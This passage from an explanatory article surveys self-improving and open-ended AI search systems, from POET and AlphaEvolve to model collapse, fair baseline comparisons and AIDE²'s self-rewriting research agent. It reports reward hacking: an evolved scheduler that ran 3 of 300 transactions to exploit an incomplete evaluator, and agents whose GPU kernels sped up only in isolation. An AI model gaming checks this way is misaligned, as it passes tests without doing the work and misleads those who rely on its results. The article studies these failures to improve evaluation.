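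But POET described each course with a few numbers, such as stump height, so it could run out of new courses, as Bugs ran out of squares. *Enhanced POET* (2020) generates the ground with a small evolving network, which allows far more shapes. It also has a better test of whether a course is new, which ranks all the walkers, past and present, by how well they do on it. If walkers A, B and C finish in that order on one course and in the order C, B, A on another, the two courses demand different skills. If the order is the same, the second course may look different but probably adds little new challenge.

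To measure progress, the researchers count the new courses the system creates and solves. A course counts if, when it appeared, it was neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers produced so far, and some walker later solved it. Random courses don't raise this count, because many are impossible, and easy ones don't either. The original system's count rose at first but slowed after about 20,000 rounds of training. The enhanced system's count was still rising when the run ended at 60,000 rounds. This is good evidence that the original system was limited by its courses. The enhanced system may still have a limit, and a thousand slightly different hills could raise its count without making the walkers good at anything else.

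### Whose idea of interesting?

In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes each task as a program, including the simulated world, the reward and the test for success. The model generates each new task from descriptions of similar tasks that agents have learned or failed. The system then prompts a model again to check whether the new task is interestingly different from the closest ones in the archive. If it is, an agent trains on it, and the system records whether the agent succeeded. Failed tasks also stay in the archive, so that the model can generate easier versions.

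A system can produce endless tasks, such as pushing three boxes, then four, then five, that all differ by any simple measure. People recognise at once that the fifth box adds nothing, and a language model trained on enough human writing can make a similar judgement, so it can be used to filter out such tasks. In these experiments, the count of tasks was higher with the filter than without it, but the count included only tasks that a model had judged interesting. This gave the system with the filter an advantage, because it used the same kind of judgement to choose its tasks.

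The model's judgement starts from human taste, because the model learned it from human writing. Human taste reflects a lot of experience of which problems lead to progress, and it is probably better than chance at picking useful ones. It is weakest on stepping stones that nobody would recognise. For example, few people would have seen promise in the Avida mutation that made a program less than half as fit. Model judgements may also be narrower than human ones. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which long conversations between language models drifted towards the same few topics wherever they began.

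A builder could test the filter by training agents on a random sample of the tasks it rejects and measuring how often the skills they learn help with later tasks. If rejected tasks help about as often as accepted ones, the filter only reflects a preference. The sample also keeps a few tasks in training that the filter would otherwise exclude.

### Models that write their own problems

Language models can supply their own tasks even without a simulated world. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model both write and solve small programming puzzles. Each puzzle asked for the output of a program on a given input, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fit a set of examples. A Python interpreter ran the code, so the correct answers did not depend on the model. R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues released the same year, uses mathematics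 questions and has no interpreter, so it treats the solving model's most common answer over several attempts as correct.

The two systems reward the writing of problems differently. If p is the share of attempts that count as correct,

Absolute Zero: reward = 1 − p, but 0 if no attempt succeeds

R-Zero: reward = 1 − 2|p − ½|

A puzzle that the solver gets right one time in ten earns a reward of 0.9 in Absolute Zero but only 0.2 in R-Zero. Absolute Zero can favour very hard puzzles because the interpreter still computes the correct answer. R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct, and its reward is highest when half the attempts disagree with that answer. These answers became less accurate as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues checked them with a stronger model and found that 79% were right in the first round and 63% in the third.

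The solver's test scores still rose over those three rounds, so training can work for a while despite a fair number of wrong answers. In Li and colleagues' longer training run, the scores then fell almost to where they had started. Chen and colleagues describe several 2026 studies of why this happens. One found that self-play lasts only if the system controls which problems enter training and ties the reward to something outside the model, and that it usually collapses if either is missing. Another found that models that write problems settle on the narrow range that earns the most reward, which leaves the solver less and less to learn.

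A correct checker doesn't guarantee stability either. Chen and colleagues cite coding experiments with reliable tests in which the success rate rose and then collapsed within a single training run, sometimes almost to zero. A decline may therefore come from an unstable training procedure rather than from wrong answers.

### Training on one's own answers

Model collapse is a more gradual decline that occurs when each generation of a model learns mainly from the output of the last. The output becomes less varied, and rare features disappear first. Suppose 1% of the solutions in the original data use an unusual method, and each new model trains on 100 solutions written by its predecessor. The chance that none of the 100 uses that method is 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). If none does, the method is missing from the next model's training data, and that model can't pass it on. Common methods can be lost in the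 same way, but this is much less likely.

Averages wander as well. Take a model that has only one thing to learn, the mean of some quantity with standard deviation σ. Each generation estimates the mean from T samples that the previous generation produced. The sampling error of one batch has variance σ²/T, and the errors add up:

new data only: variance after n generations = n × σ²/T

Now suppose each generation trains on all the data so far, including the original batch. The newest batch is only 1/n of the total, so its error shifts the estimate by only 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much variance:

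all data kept: variance after n generations = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²/T

When each generation of a linear regression model is trained on data generated by earlier ones, keeping the old data holds the expected squared error to at most π²/6, or about 1.64, times that of the first generation. After 100 generations, the typical error is about 1.3 times that of the first generation if the old data are kept, and ten times if they are thrown away. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this form in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), and found the same contrast in experiments with language models.

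The example also helps with a dispute that Chen and colleagues describe. One theoretical paper argues that a system must degenerate if the share of its information from outside shrinks towards zero. In the example, the original batch is 1% of the data after 100 generations, yet the error stays within its bound. So the argument can't apply to every way of training, and it matters whether a system discards its old data or adds to them. But keeping the old data only prevents decline, and the hundredth estimate is no better than the first.

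### Why the checker has to be better than the generator

To improve on its own answers, a model needs something that separates the good ones from the bad. Suppose it writes many answers, a checker rejects some, and the model trains on the rest until its output matches what passed. If the checker accepts a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, each round changes the odds of a correct answer as follows:

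new odds = old odds × a/b

If a and b are equal, the odds of a correct answer stay the same, however many answers the model writes. If a is 90% and b is 30%, those odds triple each round, so a model that starts at 20% correct reaches 43%, then 69%, then 87%.

In practice b, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, doesn't stay at 30%. It rises, because the wrong answers that survive each round are the ones the checker can't catch. Suppose 20% of answers are correct, 60% are obviously wrong and 20% are wrong but convincing, and the checker rejects only the obviously wrong ones. After one round, half the answers are correct and half are convincing mistakes. The checker now accepts all of them, so a second round changes nothing and the system has stagnated with half its answers wrong. A better checker that caught half of the remaining convincing mistakes in each round would raise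 the share of correct answers to 67% after one round and 80% after two.

The checker must therefore recognise mistakes that the generator still makes. It can be the same model if checking is easier than solving, as it is for a completed sudoku. Yuda Song and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the difference between a model's ability to check and its ability to solve the generation–verification gap, and measure it by how much the model's accuracy rises when it filters its own answers. They found little or no gap on factual questions, where a model that doesn't know the answer generally can't recognise it either. With repeated training, the gap closed within two or three rounds.

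An obvious response is to train the checker too, and Chen and colleagues discuss a 2026 proposal to do so. They leave open whether this solves the problem or only moves it to the checker's training, which also needs a reliable source of right answers. Absolute Zero avoids the difficulty by checking answers with a Python interpreter, which doesn't become less reliable as the puzzles get harder.

### Signs to look for

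The simplest sign is that the system accepts fewer changes, but a streak of rejections has to be fairly long to mean much. At AIDE²'s acceptance rate of about 7%, any given 30 proposals have an 11% chance of all being rejected, and any given 42 have a 5% chance. A streak of 30 is therefore to be expected somewhere in a long run. The filter may also be rejecting real improvements, especially if the current version was accepted because of a lucky score. Retesting that version and a few of the rejected ones on new tasks will help show whether this is happening.

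A system can have a high acceptance rate without finding anything new, as Bugs shows. A better test is whether new parts of the harness, such as tools and checks, still last. A neutral shadow, which replays the run with random parents and random removals, shows how long parts would last by chance. A short script can produce one without running a model, using a record of when versions entered and left the archive and how often new parts appeared. If new parts last no longer in the real archive than in the shadow, the system has stopped finding useful parts. The shadow doesn't work if the archive never drops anything, but it is still possible to count which parts the best recent versions use.

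Repeated proposals often give an earlier warning, because they show up before any testing. AM's decline, for example, was visible in the concepts it proposed. I. J. Good, the same mathematician who imagined the intelligence explosion, published a handy estimate in 1953 that he credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next proposal is a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total proposals

If 100 proposals fall into 30 kinds, and eight of those kinds have come up only once, the chance that the next proposal will be of a new kind is about 8%. This estimate assumes that the source of proposals isn't changing, so it is best to use recent ones. When the chance gets low, it may help to hide some of the history from the model. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which records of earlier failures sped up open-ended research tasks but could also keep a capable agent from trying anything outside the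 previous approach.

If the system writes its own tasks, a rising success rate may only mean that the tasks are getting easier. A grid of versions and tasks like Li and colleagues' would reveal this, but two of its cells are enough: the original, untrained model on the newest tasks, and the current model on the first round's. Here are two invented runs that both started at 50%:

| Run after ten rounds | Current model, new tasks | Original model, new tasks | Current model, first tasks |
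|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks got harder | 50% | 22% | 74% |
| Tasks got easier | 68% | 67% | 51% |

The second run has the better headline figure, but its model has learned almost nothing, and the original model would do just as well on the new tasks.

Once a system has clearly stalled, the builder can find which part is responsible by submitting a change known to help, taken from an earlier run or written by hand, as if the system had proposed it. If the loop rejects the change, the test or the acceptance rule is at fault. If the loop accepts it and further gains follow, the system had been failing to propose good changes, and a stronger model or a wider choice of parents might have produced them. If the loop accepts it but stalls again at once, the system may have little left to learn from the tasks.

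## Checking at equal cost whether the search did the work

A search may keep improving even if building on earlier versions contributes little. Every round gives the model another attempt at the problem, and the best of several hundred attempts is often good even if none of them built on an earlier one. If 500 independent attempts would have produced an equally good program, the archive and the rules for choosing parents added overhead without improving the result.

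The natural test is to run the same model on the same budget without letting it build on earlier attempts. Most of the evidence comes from systems that evolve a program for one task. These systems don't modify themselves, but they use the same loop as systems that do, and their runs are cheap enough to repeat.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Two Google DeepMind systems made this kind of search prominent. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch. The user supplies code that scores solutions, plus a program skeleton with one function left open. FunSearch keeps its programs in separate populations called islands. At each step it draws two programs from one island, favouring short ones with high scores. It shows them to a language model in order of score, labelled versions 0 and 1, and the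 model writes version 2. If the new program gives valid output, it joins the island. From time to time, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three values per coordinate where no three points lie on a line. It found one with 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known in that dimension. Its work on a related problem gave the largest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension.

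These results took around a million samples each, and only 4 of 140 runs found the 512-point set. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* also describes a test of inheritance. On a problem related to cap sets, FunSearch found a complete solution in two of five runs. A variant that always used the starting prompt found none in five, and its best solutions were smaller on average. The comparison matched the number of programs but not the number of tokens. Since FunSearch's prompts contained only two short functions, the difference in compute was probably modest.

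In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe their system as a substantial enhancement of FunSearch. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, includes several earlier programs and their scores in its prompts, and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Google Cloud reports that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and that a faster piece of code it found cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

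Google has since applied AlphaEvolve much more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants, quantum circuits with a tenth of the previous error, and help with problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Google also uses it regularly in designing its AI chips. AlphaEvolve became generally available to customers in July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

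These are real achievements, but a better program doesn't show that inheritance was needed to find it. The code behind the matrix result took 15 successive mutations, which suggests that inheritance was needed, but independent attempts might have reached the same result by another route.

### Two simple baselines

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared purpose-built systems with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt every time and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling has the model write a batch of programs, then shows it three random ones that ran successfully and asks for another batch. This repeats for several generations, and the scores are never used to choose what the model sees.

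On the mathematical problems, sequential sampling used batches of 20 for ten generations before restarting. The main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve.

| Domain | Budget | Rival | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | Matched or beat it on 4 | Matched or beat it on 6 |
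| Ten hard optimization problems | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | Beat it on 8 | Beat it on 8 |
| Ten machine-learning competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE, built for such competitions | Matched or beat it on 2 | Matched or beat it on 6 |
| Agent harnesses for competition mathematics | 50 harnesses tested, about 60 for the rival | ShinkaEvolve | About even | Not tested |

This is stronger evidence against elaborate selection than against inheritance. Sequential sampling involves inheritance, since the model reads earlier programs. It did clearly better than independent sampling in the machine-learning competitions, which suggests that showing the model some working programs can be enough, without an archive or a careful choice of parents.

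ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem, so some individual wins could be luck. The budgets were also small for the hardest problems. One of these is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593, and neither baseline got past 438. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but probably much larger. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets. They cite later work, with experiments costing hundreds of dollars each, in which a very simple system competed with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs.

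They also found that people's choices before the search could matter more than the search itself. For one inequality, where a smaller bound is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to allow a larger class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large. Prompts also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve matched its published circle-packing result in all three runs with its usual expert hints, but in only one of three without them. The same hints made both baselines perform worse.

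AlphaEvolve also depends on this kind of preparation. Gideoni and colleagues point to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a study of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, where a good formulation or a hint about a theorem could determine whether the search found a new bound or got stuck. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If one method in a comparison gets a better prompt or formulation, its search will appear to have produced gains that came from that preparation.

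### One run or forty

A fair comparison also depends on how the budget is split. Ten runs of 20 steps use as many proposals as one run of 200, but the search starts from scratch ten times and has far fewer steps to build on each start.

The number of runs can even decide which method wins. Suppose method A always scores 50, while method B scores 40 in nine runs out of ten and 80 in the tenth. With one run each, A wins on average, 50 to 44. With ten runs each, keeping the best, B's expected score is

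40 + 40 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 66

and A's is still 50.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, found such reversals in practice. They compared OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, with EvoX, which changes its own selection rule during a run, and AdaEvolve, another adaptive system. Using GPT-5 mini, they ran each system 40 times on each of five tasks, for 200 steps per run. On Cloudcast, where the task is to find a cheap way to broadcast data between cloud sites, EvoX ranked last with one run per system and first with forty.

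The best split between number of runs and steps per run also varied. With 800 proposals on PRISM, a task about scheduling language-model requests, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 steps and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 steps. On a third task, transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve seemed to need only 40 steps per run, but its top score came from an exploit, so the early peak probably reflects when the exploit appeared rather than when useful progress stopped.

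### The program that scheduled three transactions

The transaction task is to find an order in which to run 300 database transactions, divided into three workloads of 100. The score is a million divided by one more than the total running time. AdaEvolve's best program finished in 46 units of time and scored 21,277, about five times the score of the best program from independent sampling.

It had scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 297. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice in the schedule, but not that all of them appeared. EvoX's best program, which did schedule all 300, took 227 units and scored 4,386.

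This exploit appeared in only two of AdaEvolve's forty runs, so a researcher with one run would probably have missed it. Selection then spread the exploit, as it tends to do with scoring errors. In the worst run, the 69 top-ranked distinct programs all used it.

### Paying for both sides in tokens

In the companion paper *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) replayed 600 logged runs with the same three systems, five tasks and model. For each program, they counted the tokens the run had used by the time the program appeared, including retries and any extra calls the system made to steer itself.

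An evolved proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. The average ratio was 5.7. Most of the difference comes from the prompt, which includes the program to be edited and part of the archive, both of which grow during the run. An independent sample needs only the task description. So when a comparison gives both methods the same number of proposals, evolution uses nearly six times as many tokens.

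To correct this, Oved and colleagues gave each method the same budget of B tokens. Independent sampling got B/c attempts, where c is the number of tokens one sample uses. For evolution, they split B across whatever number of runs gave the best expected result. They also reran the top programs from both methods and discarded those that had skipped part of the task. The table gives evolution's best score divided by independent sampling's, as a range over the three systems.

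| Task | Cost of a proposal, in samples | Ratio at equal proposals | Ratio at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the same number of tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 task-system pairs and trailed slightly in one. It led by 23–28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. That problem asks for points to be placed in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

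Oved and colleagues' table supports a narrower conclusion than their claim that the margin that justifies these systems is often an accounting artifact. Once they had removed the exploits, evolution's average lead was already only 9% at equal proposals, and comparing at equal tokens reduced it to 7%. The audit had a much larger effect on the most striking result, AdaEvolve's ratio on transaction scheduling, which fell from 5.06 to 1.02 at equal tokens.

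### When building on earlier versions pays

These figures probably understate the value of evolution. The comparison stopped at 28 to 48 million tokens, when the 8,000 independent samples for each task ran out, while a full set of forty evolutionary runs used 194 million tokens on average. Evolution was still improving when the comparison stopped, but the last doubling of the number of independent samples had raised the score by less than 1.5% on four tasks and by 3.6% on Cloudcast. Oved and colleagues therefore call their margins lower bounds.

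Token counts are also an imperfect measure of cost, because providers usually charge more for output than for input, and much of what evolution adds is input. Suppose a proposal uses 22,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, and a sample uses 2,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. The proposal uses 5.4 times as many tokens, but costs only 2.8 times as much if output tokens are five times as expensive as input tokens.

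A 4% lead on circle packing is large, because AlphaEvolve's record beat the previous one by less than 0.1%. But the lead is much less impressive given that Gideoni and colleagues came within 0.2% of that record using independent samples from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A simple model helps explain why the benefit varies so much. Suppose a good program needs m separate improvements, and each attempt at one of them succeeds with probability p. A search that inherits can collect them one at a time, in about m/p attempts. An independent sample has to get all of them right at once, which takes about 1/pᵐ attempts. If an inherited proposal costs as much as six samples, the expected costs, measured in samples, are

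with inheritance: 6m/p

independent sampling: 1/pᵐ

| Improvements needed | Chance of each per attempt | Cost with inheritance | Cost of independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60 | 10 |
| 3 | 10% | 180 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 50% | 36 | 8 |
| 10 | 50% | 120 | 1,024 |

Inheritance helps when the path is long or each step is difficult, provided that the score rises at every step so that the search can select what to keep. A better model can make inheritance unnecessary for short paths. This fits Oved and colleagues' explanation that, on the Heilbronn problem, editing a good program keeps producing improvements for a long time.

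How much inheritance helps on a given task can depend on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution again led by 17–26% on the Heilbronn problem and 1–7% on circle packing. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it led by an average of 30% on the three systems tasks, compared with about 2% with GPT-5 mini. On Cloudcast, one of those tasks, it led by 53–59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Two other experiments favour inheritance more clearly, though neither matched the number of tokens used across methods. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) had GPT-5 propose batches of 80 ideas for training a small language model. From the second batch on, search that used the results of earlier batches beat the same number of independent ideas. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) evolved programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. It measured gains on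 a scale from 0% for a simple rule to 100% for a reference controller that could see the true state of the channel. On held-out data, independent prompting gained 16.3%, evolution from scratch 32.1%, and evolution that also started from a supplied program 51.0%. The last figure includes the value of that program.

Even where evolution wins, much of a run may be wasted. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 steps. The best program typically had only six generations of ancestors on mathematical tasks and four on programming tasks, so most proposals were on branches that did not lead to it. About 30% of added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

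Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a standard optimizer to adjust the numbers in them, with 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, the adjusted program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. So the early steps may have found a useful structure, while the later ones mostly did tuning that another method could do with less computation.

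### Does this apply to agents that rewrite themselves?

The sixfold difference in cost probably doesn't carry over to self-modifying agents, because testing them costs far more than writing the edits. If an inherited edit costs $6, an independent one costs $1, and testing either costs $350, the ratio is

(6 + 350) / (1 + 350) ≈ 1.01.

Matching the number of versions is then almost the same as matching cost, as long as all the versions cost about the same to run. But an evolved harness that makes two attempts at every task could double the cost of each test, which would raise the ratio to about 2. Token counts should therefore include the tokens the agents use during testing as well as those the system uses to write the agents.

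The more serious gap is that none of the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations tests 80 independent rewrites of the starting agent. They remove the archive or hold the improver fixed, but every variant still builds on earlier versions, so it is hard to say how much of the rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench required doing so. A good model might write some of the useful changes, such as a tool that edits single lines, at the first attempt. Getting several of them to work together in one harness seems more likely to take many successive changes.

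The harness experiment by Gideoni and colleagues is the closest existing test. When they retested the selected harnesses more carefully, ShinkaEvolve's harness had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling. Both did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. This is a warning for anyone who evolves small harnesses on noisy tests. But these harnesses made at most ten model calls per question and none edited itself, so coding agents with long harnesses could easily give a different result.

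### How to run a fair comparison

1. **Fix everything outside the search.** Give every method the same model, starting program, task description, evaluator and permitted edits. If people tune the prompt for one method, they should spend as much effort on the others.
2. **Add the simpler methods one at a time.** Start with independent rewrites of the original version. Then show the model random earlier versions, then always build on the best one, and finally use the full archive. The difference between neighbouring methods shows what each addition is worth.
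3. **Charge for everything.** Count failed proposals, retries, calls that steer the search, and all testing. Report tokens separately for input and output, and convert them to money at the same prices for every method.
4. **Use several runs and several budgets.** Plot the expected best score against cost for one run, several runs and independent sampling. Collect enough independent samples to cover the evolutionary method's whole budget, so that the comparison doesn't stop while one side is still improving.
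5. **Inspect the winners on every side.** Rerun them with a separate check that they did the whole task. Storing a simple measure of completeness with every score, such as the number of transactions scheduled, makes this much cheaper.
6. **Compare the selected versions on fresh tasks.** Give each the same budget per task and report the uncertainty in the difference.

For a self-modifying coding agent, the independent baseline could cost about as much as the original run. A builder who can't afford that can start with a smaller set of independent rewrites, drop the weak ones after a few tasks, and compare the best remaining rewrite with the best evolved version available at the same total cost. If the two perform about equally well, the builder has no reason yet to pay for a longer search.

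## Checking that the gains hold on other tasks

A search can beat independent attempts at equal cost and still produce an agent that is better only on the tasks used to select it. Researchers check how far a gain extends by freezing the finished agent and changing one thing about the test.

| What is new | Explanation that a lasting gain rules out | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the same task | The agent fitted the particular examples it practised on | It has tricks for that one task |
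| Tasks of the same kind | Its harness contains hints for individual tasks | It suits only one benchmark or kind of work |
| The domain or the foundation model | It suits only the original domain, or only the original model | It fails in other domains or with other models |

The least demanding test is to try the system on new data. *DynaHarness* (2026), which describes a harness that evolves around a robot-control model, tested four frozen versions of the harness on 800 starting states generated afterwards for the same tasks. The success rate rose by 14.3 points from the first version to the last during development, and by 14.4 points on the new states. So the harness had not merely fitted the original states, but it might still not help on other tasks.

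Gains hold less reliably on new tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) splits Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, into 45 tasks for evolving a harness, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, the evolved and original harnesses both scored 63.2% on the final test. One model gained 1.2 points and another lost 1.4, a difference of about one successful attempt in each case. A test this small could miss a gain of a few points.

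By contrast, *StarHarness* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from evolving harnesses for three kinds of office and IT work. Scores rose by 45.0, 22.0 and 23.0 points on the tasks used for evolution, and by 31.7, 15.1 and 29.3 points on the others. The difference may arise because Terminal-Bench needs little more than a shell and a basic prompt, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest, whereas business software has many unwritten rules that a harness can supply. One accepted change, for instance, made the agent count dates from the simulated clock.

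A search can succeed even when the gap between the two scores is large. In an experiment in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026), an agent selected on the same tasks it had evolved on scored 100% on those tasks and 66.7% on test tasks. An agent selected on separate tasks scored 67.3% on the test tasks, and one that never evolved scored 63.6%. Reusing the tasks inflated the reported score by 33 points but lowered the test score by only 0.6 points.

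Methods that look equally good can perform differently in a new domain. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods that both gained 17.1 points on validation tasks. AHE, which edits the whole harness, gained 9.1 points on new tasks from the same sources and 6.3 on exam questions from other subjects. TF-GRPO, which collects written lessons from groups of attempts, gained 3.6 points on the new tasks but lost 2.5 on the exam questions. The methods were only three tasks apart on the first test and seven on the second, so this is weak evidence that AHE transfers better.

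An average gain across other benchmarks can come mostly from one of them. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol evolved a 49-line harness. The harness's average score rose by about 5 points on held-out tasks from the five benchmarks used for evolution, and by about 12.5 points on five others. But most of the second gain came from one information-search benchmark, and scores on the other four changed little.

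A higher average can also hide tasks that the agent no longer solves. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 evolved agents and their original versions eight attempts at every task. Every evolved agent gained some tasks, which it solved at least once and its original never did, and lost others that only its original solved. One agent, evolved with Hyperagents on a banking benchmark, gained 13 tasks and lost 10 while its success rate rose by 5.2 points. Some of this turnover is luck, because an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has only a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight. Success rates rose for 10 of the 16 agents on tasks kept out of the evolution, and for 7 on a different benchmark.

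### AIDE²: a public score and a private grade

AIDE², Weco AI's system for rewriting an AI research agent, has been through all of these tests. It has two loops. In the inner loop, the research agent gets working code and a way to score it, such as a program that trains a model and a measure of that model's accuracy. The agent tries out changes, seeing only a public score, until it has spent a fixed number of dollars on model calls and running its code. Then it submits one solution.

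The system scores the submitted solution on private data. An agent's grade is its average private score over the T tasks:

g(a) = (1/T) Σₜ (private score of a's solution to task t)

In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and rewrites the incumbent's code. If the rewrite gets a higher grade, it becomes the new incumbent. Every version has the same budget for each task. The tasks came from machine learning, contest-style optimization and the design of agent harnesses. Gemini 3 Flash powered the inner loop and Claude Opus 4.7 the outer one. The outer loop ran on the harness of Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years.

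*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* reports that about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score, so the private grade changed which rewrites the loop kept. But the private grade protects only against an inner agent that fits the public data. The outer loop could still select a rewrite that scored well by luck.

In its main run, which lasted eight days, the loop accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The main run's final grade was 0.778, up from 0.703 and above the human-built production agent's 0.749. Its seven gains averaged 0.011 each. The researchers consider differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs, so some of the seven gains may have been due to chance.

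### Four benchmarks from outside the run

The researchers then tested the starting agent, the incumbents from steps 47 and 85, and the human-built agent on four benchmarks that had not been used for selection. Three belong to the same families as the selection tasks: ALE-Bench (optimization problems from programming contests), MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) and FML-Bench (research codebases). The fourth, WeatherBench 2, is a new domain, in which the agent improves the physics code of a weather model. The researchers ran FML-Bench with GPT-5.4 and WeatherBench 2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those two also tested whether the gains hold when the model changes.

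| Benchmark and measure | Tasks × runs | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, contest performance | 10 × 10 | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench, percentile (0 to 1) | 22 × 3 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench, improvement (%) | 18 × 3 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
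| WeatherBench 2, gain in forecast skill | 1 × 3 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The margins are one standard error. The step-47 agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks by more than 2.5 standard errors of the difference, although the WeatherBench 2 result comes from three runs on a single task. This is good evidence that the first five accepted rewrites produced real and fairly general gains.

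The evidence for the last two rewrites is narrower. The step-85 agent was clearly better than the step-47 agent only on ALE-Bench, where it led by 77 points, or 2.8 standard errors. On the other three benchmarks the two were within one standard error of each other, with the later agent slightly behind on two. This is compatible with continued accumulation, but only in one kind of work. If rewrites are graded on their average over different kinds of task, a rewrite that helps with one kind and does nothing for the rest will be accepted. Both agents also arrived at the same family of changes in every run of the weather task, so there may have been little left to gain on it.

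It's also unclear how much the later rewrites depended on the earlier ones. One way to find out would be to remove an early rewrite from the final agent and see whether the later ones still help.

The step-85 agent's advantage over the human-built agent is less impressive than it looks in the table. The step-85 agent was far ahead on ALE-Bench, but there the human-built agent did no better than the starting agent. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the step-85 and human-built agents' results were too close to tell which was better.

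### Less reward hacking

To see whether selection had made the agents more prone to reward hacking, the researchers gave them a new kind of task, speeding up GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in AI training. Each agent could see how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into the training code of real models, making 38 kernel-model pairs. They counted a pair as reward hacking if the kernel had run more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup.

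The rate fell from 55% (21 pairs) for the starting agent to 39% (15 pairs) at step 47 and 32% (12 pairs) at step 85. The human-built agent's rate was 39%. The fall from 21 pairs to 12 is probably real, but the final agent's three-pair lead over the human-built agent could easily be luck.

The measure is also rather crude. A kernel written in good faith counts as a hack if it works badly inside a larger program. An agent could lower its hack rate by finding fewer speedups of any kind, since a kernel that is no faster in isolation never counts as a hack.

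### What the rewrites changed

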